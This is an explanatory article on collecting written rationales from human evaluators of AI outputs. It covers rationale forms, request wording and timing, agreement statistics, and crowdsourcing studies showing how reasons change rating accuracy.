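# Asking people to justify AI outputs: written reasons as a way of evaluating AI systems

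## What a written reason adds to a rating

In human evaluation of an AI system, people called *evaluators* judge the system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary of a news article. Most studies ask evaluators for a *rating*, a verdict without reasons, given as a score on a scale, a label, or a choice between two outputs. Some studies also ask for a *rationale*, the reasons a person gives for a verdict or for an output, either written freely or marked in the text. Ratings are quick to collect and easy to average, while rationales take longer to write and someone has to read them.

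Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long her landlord has to return her deposit. The chatbot gives the wrong deadline and condescendingly implies that she damaged the flat. Two evaluators each rate the answer 3 out of 5. The first takes off two points for the wrong deadline. The second never checked the deadline and takes off two points for the condescension. A developer who sees only the average of 3.0 cannot tell whether to work on the system's factual accuracy or its tone, or that one evaluator missed the more serious fault. The developer would have learned both if each evaluator had written a sentence explaining their rating.

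Real evaluations show the same pattern. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) had three academic researchers judge chatbot answers over several rounds. In one case, all three gave the same yes/no verdict on an answer about AI in public schools, but one thought it was out of date, another thought it was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic. In another, two evaluators complained that a travel-planning answer lacked a train timetable, but one gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other a middling one. The third gave it full marks without comment. Three evaluators are too few to show how common such cases are, but the study does show that people can give the same score for different reasons.

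An *atomic reason* is one checkable point, separated from the rest of a rationale. For example, anyone with access to the relevant law can test the reason "The deadline is wrong", but no one can test a rating of 3 on its own.

### Scales, pairwise preferences and kappa

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human evaluation in computational linguistics, lists scoring scales and pairwise comparison as typical ways of collecting judgements. Evaluators use a scale to rate how good one output is. A *pairwise preference* is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, often with the option of a tie. The survey also found that only around half of the papers it examined gave the evaluators' guidelines or justified the qualities they were asked to judge. Readers of the other papers have little to help them work out what a score of 4 meant.

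Developers and researchers also use these ratings to train and test other models. A *reward model* is trained on human ratings to score outputs, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. An *AI judge* is a language model that rates the outputs of AI systems, and researchers commonly test one by comparing its ratings with human ones. When people have given reasons, researchers can also measure *rationale consistency*, the share of human atomic reasons that the AI judge also gives.

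The usual check on ratings is to have several people rate the same outputs and see how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two evaluators who approve of nearly everything will agree often by luck. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Take two evaluators who each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not:

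| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 80 | 10 |
| **A: not acceptable** | 5 | 5 |

Evaluators A and B agree on 85 of 100 answers. A accepts 90% of the answers and B accepts 85%. If each accepted answers at random at those rates, both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so they would agree on 78% by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. If each had accepted half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

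In Mei and colleagues' own work, assistants matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes/no questions about the papers, but kappa was only 0.51. For pairwise preferences, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a study in which six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. The researchers dropped one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Between any two of the remaining five, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 on the pairs where both people picked a winner. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner.

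According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), agreement statistics measure how far people apply the same labels to the same items. They don't show why people chose those labels, so the tenant's two evaluators would simply count as agreeing.

### Errors that a single score hides

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) measured what an overall score leaves out. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each of the same outputs contained each of ten types of error. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information from the request) lowered it much less, so an output with factual errors could still get a respectable score.

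Asking about each error separately did not fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. This limits what any rationale can reveal, because an evaluator who misses an error due to a confident tone will not write it down.

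Pairwise preferences have the same weakness. LMArena, a public website, uses visitors' votes to rank AI models. Visitors see two models' responses side by side and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed about 136,000 of these votes from April to July 2025. For mathematical questions with a definite answer, they had two AI judges mark the responses and kept the cases where the judges agreed. When only one response was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still chose a winner in 56% of cases, which suggests that something other than correctness decided the vote. Even for bare greetings such as "hi there", where the responses barely differed, voters chose a winner 79% of the time.

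The reasons behind a vote are hard to recover later if nobody recorded them. Claude models did unusually well on data-processing questions, and to find out why, Jung and colleagues used a language model to generate possible reasons for the votes. Its answer, correctness and precision, is plausible but remains a guess, because nobody had asked the voters.

### Three questions that sound alike

A *verdict rationale* is an evaluator's explanation of their own rating, given in answer to "Why did you rate it that way?" Verdict rationales collected over many outputs could show which criteria evaluators apply, whether they follow their instructions and which faults they notice, but only if people can report what influenced their ratings. Experiments on *choice blindness* give reason to doubt that they can, because participants fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and often give reasons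 for the option they did not choose.

An evaluator who is asked "What justifies this output?" gives an *output rationale*, which is a case for the AI's output regardless of what the evaluator thinks of it. Someone who would rate the answer to the tenant 1 out of 5 might still point out that it correctly tells her to write to the landlord first. Output rationales are therefore poor evidence of what the evaluator prefers, but they could be used to measure how good a case people can make for an output and how much of that case holds up when checked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, similarly treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it.

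Evaluators who are asked why a system produced an answer can only guess, because they see the answer but not what caused it inside the system. A guess such as "It mixed up two countries' laws" may give an engineer something useful to test, but confirming it takes experiments on the system itself. A collection of such guesses measures what people believe about AI.

Researchers mix up these requests partly because the word "explanation" covers them all. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, makes this complaint about datasets in language research, where the question "why does this text have this label?" is so open that researchers substitute narrower questions and then treat the results as interchangeable. Tan adds that people can explain labels that are wrong, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence that the verdict was right.

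### From teaching classifiers to checking evaluators

The method began as a way to reduce the amount of training data needed. A program that learns to sort film reviews into positive and negative normally gets only the text and the label, and must infer which of several hundred words mattered. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that the people who label the reviews should also highlight the phrases that support the label.

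For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. If x stands for the words of a positive review, v for the copy and w for the weights the classifier has learned, training pushes towards

w·x − w·v ≥ μ,

where μ is the required drop in confidence. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews already brought it to 91.7%.

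Four people labelled some reviews with highlighting and others without. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of them, as the researchers had hoped, but the fourth took about four and a half times as long. Labelling and highlighting together was still faster than doing them separately, presumably because a reader who has settled on a label has already found some of the evidence.

Zaidan and colleagues also distinguished two tasks that later work often conflates. In one, people received the label and only had to justify it, much as an output rationale justifies an answer that someone else supplied. In the other, they chose the label themselves and then justified it, which is a verdict rationale. The highlights that trained the classifier came from the first task, in which one of the researchers marked up 1,800 reviews already knowing the correct labels. Highlights could also be ambiguous.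 Four passages that one person marked as grounds for a positive label overlapped with passages that another marked as grounds for a negative one, including a sentence that conceded a film's "numerous flaws" before praising it.

The people in that study were researchers and paid students, and nobody doubted their good faith. That changed with crowdsourcing, when researchers began buying thousands of labels from strangers online. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, argued that rationales could be used to check both the evaluators and their verdicts. Someone who clicks at random must still produce a believable supporting passage, which may be as much work as doing the task honestly. A second worker can verify a verdict from a short excerpt without reading the whole document. When a worker disagrees with the official answer, the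 rationale may show that the official answer is wrong. The researchers tested the approach on judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search topic.

### What stated reasons revealed about the criteria

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* how much written comments can add to a low accuracy figure. They recruited 780 people online, gave each of them five short passages, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

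The comments helped explain the failure. The researchers sorted 150 comments from the GPT-3 group. About 47% of the points concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. The others were based on beliefs about what machines can do; one person judged a text human "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about". Evaluators were looking for clumsy language, but the model wrote fluently. They also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes, formality and clarity were signs of a human author or a machine.

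Only people who answered "definitely human-written" were asked "Why did you select this rating?" Everyone else was asked what they would change to make the text seem more human. Many of the "reasons" are therefore suggested improvements, from which the researchers inferred the criteria.

A follow-up gave new evaluators three practice examples with explanations. The share of points about content doubled to 50%, but accuracy reached only 55%, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The practice improved the criteria people cited more than it improved their judgments. Clark and colleagues still advised researchers to ask evaluators to explain their decisions, since evaluators may use different criteria from the ones the study intended.

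Some people do much better than a coin toss at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to tell machine-written articles from human ones and required a paragraph of explanation for each verdict. Four who seldom or never used language models for writing performed close to chance. The majority vote of the five who used them often was wrong on one article out of 300, even though the articles came from much stronger models than GPT-3. The explanations partly show why the groups differed. The infrequent users treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial".

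One of those five experts caught 93% of an early batch of AI articles that software had paraphrased to avoid detection, but later caught only 17% of those written by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro. The detection rate showed the drop, and the written explanations suggested that it happened because this expert had relied too heavily on signs of informality.

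## Choosing the form, wording and timing of the request

A researcher who asks evaluators for rationales has to choose the form of the rationale, the wording of the request, and whether people give their reasons before or after their rating. These choices affect which reasons people give and how much work it takes to check them.

### Five ways to record the same reasons

Suppose the chatbot in the tenant example answered: "Your landlord has 60 days to return the deposit. Repayment is often slow when a tenant hasn't looked after the flat. Write to your landlord first, and keep a copy." The legal deadline is 30 days, and the tenant never mentioned any damage. An evaluator who notices both problems rates the answer 2 out of 5. Their reasons might look like this in five different forms:

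| Form | What the evaluator submits |
|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | "60 days"; "when a tenant hasn't looked after the flat" |
| Copied excerpt | "Your landlord has 60 days to return the deposit." |
| Free text | "The deadline is wrong. It's 30 days, so she could wait a month longer than she needs to, and that's my main problem with it. It also hints that she damaged the flat, which is rude. Telling her to write first is good advice." |
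| Sentences per criterion | Accuracy: "The deadline is 30 days, not 60." Tone: "It hints that she damaged the flat." Usefulness: "Writing first is good advice, but the wrong date could cost her a month." |
| List of atomic reasons | (1) The legal deadline is 30 days, not 60. (2) The answer implies that the tenant damaged the flat. (3) The advice to write to the landlord first is sound. |

Highlights are quick to make, and they show exactly where the evaluator saw a problem. Software can also compare two people's highlights without anyone reading them. But a highlight on "60 days" doesn't show what is wrong, so a checker has to guess the objection before testing it. Evaluators also need a separate way to mark anything the answer leaves out, because they can't highlight missing text.

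Missing highlights are hard to interpret too. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which evaluators of English-to-German machine translations highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, then score the translation from 0 to 100. To check that the evaluators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Evaluators scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time but highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, so some of them must have lowered the score without marking the cause. The amount of highlighting also varied between groups of evaluators, with one marking an average of 0.45 errors per passage and another marking 1.00 in the same translations.

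A copied excerpt is most useful when the output is long, because a second person can check the verdict without reading the rest. Software can confirm that the excerpt is in the output. An evaluator could also paste in a sentence from the relevant law, which a highlighting tool wouldn't allow. But an excerpt explains the objection no better than a highlight, and an evaluator who copies only the worst passage leaves out lesser complaints, such as the hint about damage.

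Evaluators can use free text to explain what is wrong, why it matters and which problem mattered most. But someone has to read it all, and two evaluators may make the same point in different words. For this reason, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) splits free-text rationales into atomic reasons before comparing them with the reasons given by AI judges.

To get more orderly reasons from the start, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) required crowdworkers in early tests of *MicroTalk* to cite numbered rules from the instructions. They hoped this would also make the reasons faster to write and check, but it proved cumbersome, and they switched to an ordinary text box.

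If a free-text rationale doesn't mention tone, the tone may have been fine or the evaluator may never have considered it. Asking for a sentence or two on each criterion removes that doubt, but evaluators then have to comment on criteria that didn't affect their rating, and checkers have more to read. Writing the comments is also slow. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected a preference and a reason on each of five criteria, which took an average of 12 minutes per pair of answers.

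Breaking a judgement into criteria doesn't necessarily improve it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), evaluators judged outputs designed to differ in quality, either by scoring them against a list of criteria or by choosing the better of two. Scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes, compared with 1.92 minutes for choosing. It also recovered the intended order of quality less well, with an average rank correlation of 0.15 against 0.91. The gap was smaller on a measure based on win rates (0.54 against 0.67). The study compared ratings, so it doesn't show whether using criteria also makes written reasons worse.

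Atomic reasons are the easiest to check, but the list in the table no longer shows that the wrong deadline mattered most, or that it mattered because it could delay the tenant. Researchers can keep both versions by collecting free text and splitting it afterwards, but they need to check that the splitting hasn't changed the meaning.

### An experiment on instructions and highlighting tools

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) tested how much the instructions and the software affect what people highlight. They recruited 332 people online, who each read the same ten film reviews, labelled each one positive or negative, and then highlighted words that supported the label. Each of the experiment's three phases used different participants, and the researchers analysed data from 18 people for each version of the task.

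The first phase compared six wordings. One, for example, asked for the most important words and phrases, while another asked for all the relevant ones. A third asked only for words that would suggest the same opinion in other reviews. Two told people to aim for 10% to 20% of the words, and one of these came with a running count. The wording made little difference to how much people highlighted. The median participant highlighted between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the version, and the differences weren't statistically significant. People who received the same instructions varied much more, with a quarter highlighting less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter more than 18.2%.

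Participants almost always agreed on whether a review was positive, but they often highlighted different words. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for any number of people, was at least 0.8 for the labels on every review but only about 0.3 for the highlights. Three evaluators are too few to show which words readers in general find important. When the researchers compared random groups of three who had received different instructions, the correlation between the words they chose was about 0.6. It was above 0.9 when they compared the full groups of 18.

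The third phase showed that a small software change could matter more than the instructions. Some participants could drag the cursor across a whole phrase, while others had to click each word separately. Without dragging, the median share of highlighted words fell from 14.2% to 5.7%, and to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

One review called its film the "worst movie I have seen". Everyone in this phase who highlighted reasons marked "worst", but the number who marked the whole phrase fell from nine of 18 with dragging to three without it, and to one when the instructions asked only for words. A researcher looking only at the highlights could easily mistake these differences for differences of opinion. Agreement was highest in the words-only version, with an alpha of 0.38, but those highlights lost context because people mostly marked single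 words.

Labelling and highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. A researcher with a fixed budget must decide whether the highlights are worth more than labels on about 2.5 times as many reviews. Sullivan and colleagues used only film reviews, where the writer's opinion is usually explicit. Highlights on AI answers could vary even more, because evaluators may disagree about the facts as well as about which words matter.

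### Asking for comparisons, evidence and both sides

When evaluators choose between two answers, "What does each answer do better than the other?" is a better question than "Why is this one better?", which often isn't specific enough. An evaluator might reply to the second question with "It gives the right deadline," which explains the choice only if the other answer got the deadline wrong.

Asking evaluators to explain two separate scores can't replace asking them to compare the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), evaluators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then chose one and justified the choice. Even when both answers had the same helpfulness score, evaluators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Explanations of the scores would have missed the reasons for those preferences. The researchers didn't let evaluators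 choose a tie, because they wanted them to look harder for differences. But evaluators who see no real difference may justify their choice with a trivial one.

People also give different reasons when they explain a particular choice than when they describe their values in general. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the justifications from that dataset and in a survey called PRISM, where people described what they wanted from AI. Tone was mentioned in 3.6% of the justifications and 25.5% of the survey responses, and fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. Different people took part and the justifications concerned particular conversations, so the wording of the question can't explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher who wants to know how much people care about fairness shouldn't rely on their reasons for choices where fairness may not come up, such as preferring one recipe to another.

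A request can also require evidence. The crowdworkers recruited by Drapeau and colleagues had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place, using only the sentence and a set of rules. Accurate workers tended to reason from the rules, while the least accurate often relied on outside knowledge. One of the least accurate defended an answer by saying that they had lived through the events. An instruction such as "Quote the words you object to and say what is wrong with them" would make reasons based on outside knowledge easier to spot. Evaluators can't quote an omission, so the instruction should also tell them to state anything that is missing.

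A two-sided verdict rationale gives the evaluator's reasons for their rating and the best reasons against it. For example, the evaluator who gave the tenant's answer 2 out of 5 might add that the advice to write first is sound. This shows that they noticed the good advice but thought the faults outweighed it, whereas a one-sided rationale might suggest they had missed it. Unlike an output rationale, a two-sided verdict rationale explains the evaluator's own rating.

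In the second phase of their study, Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to highlight words that supported their label, then words that might support the opposite one. The median participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words for the opposite label and 10.3% to 12.9% for their own. Highlights for the chosen label alone therefore left out some evidence that participants could see. However, participants agreed less on the evidence for the opposite label, and collecting both sides took 3.8 times as long as labelling alone.

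Some of the opposite evidence was also weak. One negative review warned "Madsen fans" that the actor Michael Madsen barely appears in the film. Seven of the 18 people in two of the groups marked "Madsen fans" as a sign of a positive review. Others marked "interesting" as positive evidence in a sentence that said the story was "not very interesting". Evaluators who have to find something good in a bad answer may do the same, so the form should let them say they found nothing.

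### Reasons before or after the rating

No experiments seem to have varied only the order in which people give reasons and ratings when they evaluate AI outputs. Sullivan and colleagues always asked for the label first. Kocmi and colleagues had evaluators highlight errors first so that they would have the errors in view when scoring. This method produced rankings of translation systems closer to an expert panel's than plain scoring did, but the two methods also used different people and procedures, so the order may not be the cause. The closest tests come from other kinds of judgement.

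Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment*, asked people to remember a good or bad meal out, rate it from 1 to 5, and write a review of at least 30 words. In the first experiment, with 219 people, those who rated first gave more extreme ratings. The average rating for good meals was 4.86 when the rating came first and 4.21 when the review came first. For bad meals, the averages were 1.87 and 2.24. A second experiment with 232 people showed the same pattern.

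The paper's statistics contain at least one error. It gives a standard deviation of 0.92 for the average of 4.86, but ratings from 1 to 5 with that average can't vary that much. Even if the effect is real, the experiments can't show which order is more accurate, because nobody knows the correct rating for a remembered meal.

Writing reasons first can make judgements worse. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how well pairs of stories matched. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers and he promises not to shoot at hawks again. A good match might replace the hawk and the hunter with two countries but keep the plot. A superficial match might keep the bird and the hunter but change how one event leads to another.

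In their second experiment, with 128 students, those who wrote reasons before rating gave the superficial matches an average of 3.5, compared with 3.0 for those who rated straight away and 2.8 for those who did a crossword first. All three groups rated the good matches about the same, between 3.8 and 3.9, so writing reasons made students less able to tell the two kinds of match apart. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, ratings were also higher after writing, but the students did not become significantly worse at telling the matches apart.

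The researchers attribute this to people writing down what is easy to put into words and then giving it too much weight. The students mentioned far more similarities than differences, and most of the similarities concerned single actions rather than the plot. Evaluators of AI answers could do something similar, because they can easily describe a spelling mistake or an unfriendly phrase but may struggle to explain why an argument doesn't hold together.

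*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias* reports that serving judges in China were less influenced by material designed to make them dislike a defendant if they had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may have come from slowing down rather than from writing. Researchers who want more careful ratings could try a short delay first, since it takes less work than writing a paragraph.

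Evaluators can also give a provisional rating, write their reasons and then decide whether to change the rating. Drapeau and colleagues had 116 crowdworkers answer each question, justify the answer and then read a counter-argument. Accuracy rose from 66% before the counter-argument to 71% after it. Another 51 workers, who only answered the questions, were right 59% of the time. The researchers couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in ability.

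The counter-arguments in that experiment came from accurate workers. In an early version of the system, almost as many people abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered didn't help either.

Whenever evaluators can revise a rating, researchers should save both versions. *Jev-ToM* (2026) describes a procedure in which people answered questions about stories before seeing the attached reasons, and the researchers stored any later revisions separately. The first rating shows what the evaluator thought without help, and the difference between the two ratings shows how much the reasons changed their mind. Even the first rating isn't quite the same as one from a study without reasons, because after the first few outputs evaluators know they will have to explain themselves.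 Measuring that effect requires a separate group that gives only ratings.

### Required or optional reasons

Optional comment boxes save time, but the people who fill them in may not be typical. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) examined 30 open-ended questions put to a large panel of US adults. Between 4% and 25% of people left the box empty, depending on the question, with a median of 13%. The median was 17% for questions that asked for several sentences and 12% for those that asked for a word or a short sentence.

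Women skipped more often than men, younger adults more often than older adults, Black and Hispanic adults more often than White adults, and people with less formal education more often than those with more. People who leaned towards neither main political party had a median skipping rate of 31%, compared with 13% for supporters of either party. People on phones and tablets skipped 15% of the time, compared with 11% for those on computers.

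Some groups also wrote less when they did answer. People with a postgraduate degree averaged 107 characters, while those with a high school diploma or less averaged 74. Answers from computers averaged 113 characters, and answers from phones averaged 80.

Paid evaluators may skip requests for reasons less often than survey panellists, but the same imbalance could distort a study of AI outputs. Everyone's rating would count equally, while the reasons would come disproportionately from educated people using computers. If those people care more about sources and others care more about plain language, a tally of the reasons would overstate how much sources matter to evaluators as a whole. Evaluators might also be more willing to write about outputs that annoyed them, which would make the reasons more negative than the ratings.

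Making reasons compulsory avoids most of this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required 10 to 50 words with every choice between two AI answers, which also limited the differences in length. But evaluators don't always give a reason when they fill in the box. Pew Research Center counted even "??" as a response, and an evaluator can reach a ten-word minimum by repeating the verdict. An option such as "I can't explain my choice" would let evaluators admit this instead of inventing a reason, and would let researchers count how often it happens. If reasons for every output would cost too much, researchers can require them for a random sample, so that evaluators don't choose which ratings to explain.

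## Whether ratings improve when evaluators must give reasons

Having to give a reason might make evaluators rate more accurately, even if nobody reads the reason. Researchers can test this by collecting ratings with and without reasons, then comparing the accuracy of the ratings alone. The fullest such test is *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), which used web pages rather than AI outputs. The same team extended it in a 2020 paper on crowdsourced rationales (Kutlu and colleagues).

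### Three ways of judging 700 web pages

The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a search topic, such as finding a dog to adopt, and rated a web page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". For the main results, the researchers reduced the ratings to relevant or not relevant and compared them with official answers from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations organised by a US government institute.

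Every page received five judgements under each of three designs:

- **Rating only.** Workers rated the page and did nothing else.
- **Rating with excerpt.** Workers also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. If the text hadn't helped, for example because the useful part was a picture, they typed a fixed sentence to say so. This happened about 10% of the time.
- **Review.** One worker gave a rating and an excerpt. Four others saw the page, the rating and the excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating and explained why in their own words.

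| Design | One person | Two people | Five people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | – | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating with excerpt | 80% | – | 92% | 0.79 |
| Review | – | 85% | 96% | 0.85 |

The percentages show how often the result matched the official answer. For five people, the result was their majority vote. The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the 80% and 92%, so the improvement came from asking for excerpts rather than from using them. A stricter comparison, which also separated relevant pages from highly relevant ones, showed a similar gain for single judgements, from 47% to 64%.

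Combining several people's ratings narrowed the gap between the designs. When workers gave excerpts, accuracy came close to 90% with three judgements, and further judgements added little. Without excerpts, accuracy kept rising up to the fifth judgement but still ended lower. A statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable raised accuracy without excerpts from 84% to 86% but left accuracy with excerpts at 92%, perhaps because asking for excerpts had already removed much of the careless work.

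The review design also let reviewers catch slips. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to the search for a dog but quoted a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes. The reviewer saw that the excerpt contradicted the rating and changed it to "definitely relevant". With a single reviewer, the design was about as accurate as five people giving only ratings.

Kutlu and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. The reviewers would then have been right on 96% of pages, the same as the five-person result, so the 82% figure probably describes the four reviewers' combined answer. A typical reviewer may have done worse.

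The kappa of 0.85 also makes the review design look better than it is, because all the reviewers of a page saw the same rating and excerpt. People who start from the same suggestion may agree partly because they accept it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested this in machine translation by planting false error marks among the marks evaluators reviewed. The median reviewer left 8.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 13.5% in English-to-German ones. One reviewer left 78.8% unchanged.

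Asking for excerpts seemed to add very little time. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 seconds without, whereas highlighting roughly doubled the time for most people in Zaidan and colleagues' study. But these workers were only 8% of the total and supplied about half of the judgements. Time also fell more slowly with practice when workers had to give excerpts, so excerpts would probably add more time in a study where many people each make only a few judgements.

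### Filtering ratings by overlapping excerpts

McDonnell and colleagues then tried to use the excerpts to discard bad ratings. They expected accurate workers to copy similar passages, so an excerpt unlike anyone else's might signal a careless judgement.

The software gave every pair of excerpts for a page a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how many characters matched. The threshold for each page was its highest score, rounded down to the nearest tenth. The software kept a rating only if the excerpt submitted with it reached that threshold when compared with at least one other excerpt.

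If the two most similar excerpts for a page have a similarity score of 0.87, the threshold is 0.8. A third excerpt that scores 0.82 against either of them is kept. Two excerpts that score no more than 0.3 against any other are discarded, along with their ratings. The remaining three workers decide the result by majority vote.

Filtering with a threshold raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. A simpler version, which always kept the three ratings with the most similar excerpts, reached 93%. The threshold version matched the review design without anyone reviewing the first worker's answer.

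The improvement disappeared in a larger follow-up. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected almost 25,000 judgements with excerpts on about 5,000 pages. Filtering lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 77.9% with a majority vote, and from 79.8% to 74.9% with the method that gives more weight to reliable workers.

Similar excerpts can be a poor sign of accuracy. The researchers expected workers to copy the first plausible passage, because workers earned more by finishing quickly. Two people who stop reading at the same paragraph will match closely, and someone who finds better evidence further down will match neither of them. If two workers type the fixed sentence for unhelpful text, their entries also match perfectly. The threshold then becomes 1.0, and the software discards anyone who quoted the page unless another worker copied exactly the same words.

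The same problem would arise in evaluating AI outputs. If four evaluators object to a chatbot's tone and a fifth notices that it gave the wrong legal deadline, a filter that keeps only shared reasons would discard the most important objection.

### How much the web-page result proves

The published figures for the 700 pages are inconsistent. On a yes/no question, chance agreement is at least 50%, so a kappa of 0.61 means that pairs of workers agreed at least 80% of the time. Since they were right only 65% of the time, they must have shared many of their mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most voters share. A vote among five people could therefore be right at most about 78% of the time, but the reported figure is 84%. For the excerpt design, the limit is about 87% and the reported figure is 92%. Some of the figures must be wrong or come from different calculations. Every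 measure still favours the excerpt design, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Differences between the workers could also explain part of the gain. Workers chose their own tasks and were paid five cents per judgement whether or not it required an excerpt, so anyone who wanted to click quickly through hundreds of pages had good reason to avoid or abandon the excerpt task. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Using the 43% of the data that survived a later loss, they checked whether the excerpt task had attracted more experienced workers. It hadn't, and accuracy was higher with excerpts for both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and inexperienced ones (74.7% against 61.5%). But experience isn't a reliable measure of care, so this check can't show whether careless workers had avoided or abandoned the excerpt task.

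For a researcher who recruits from an open website, it may not matter whether excerpts make people more careful or drive careless people away, because the ratings improve either way. It matters a lot to a company with a fixed team of evaluators who can't avoid the task, because the company would gain nothing if the improvement came only from people leaving.

The 2018 follow-up can't settle the question because every worker had to give an excerpt, but it does show how much accuracy depends on other conditions. A majority vote of five was 80% accurate, compared with 92% in the earlier study, which used different pages, topics and official answers. On a subset of 370 pages, accuracy was 67.3% when workers switched between topics, as in the original study, and 78.1% when they finished one topic before starting another. This difference of almost 11 points is larger than the 8 points that excerpts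 added to a vote of five in 2016.

Some of the crowd's apparent errors weren't errors. In 200 cases where the crowd's combined rating differed from the official answer, two of the researchers judged the pages themselves and agreed with the official answer only 51.5% of the time. They attributed 21.5% of the cases to mistakes by the official assessors and 20% to differences of opinion, such as how much useful information makes a page relevant. Despite the crowd's lower accuracy, ranking search engines by its ratings gave almost the same order as ranking them by the official answers on the same pages, with a rank correlation of 0.95. More accurate individual ratings may therefore make little difference to a developer who only wants to know which of several systems is best.

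In an image-labelling experiment by Chang and colleagues (2017), however, which Kutlu and colleagues discuss, asking workers to justify their labels didn't make the labels more accurate. Those workers gave reasons in their own words instead of copying an excerpt, and they explained only the labels on which they disagreed with others.

*ER-Test* (2022) reports a kappa of 0.74 among online workers who gave only labels and 0.70 among those who also gave explanations. The researchers had already selected workers with a preliminary task and removed those who submitted empty or careless responses. If asking for reasons helps mainly by discouraging careless work, it should help little in a group like this. But kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, and the researchers were mainly testing how long the work took.

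### Effort and the expectation of being checked

Kutlu and colleagues suggest two ways that requiring an excerpt could make workers more accurate. First, guessing saves little time if the worker must still find a believable passage, and an honest but hurried worker has to look for evidence and may change their mind if they can't find any. Second, workers may take more care because they expect someone to read the excerpt and refuse to pay for bad work. The researchers measured only the combined effect of the two.

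Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that it leads to more careful and self-critical thought only under particular conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it. They must not know what the audience thinks, but must believe that the audience is well informed, wants accurate answers, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about how they reach a judgement rather than which judgement they reach.

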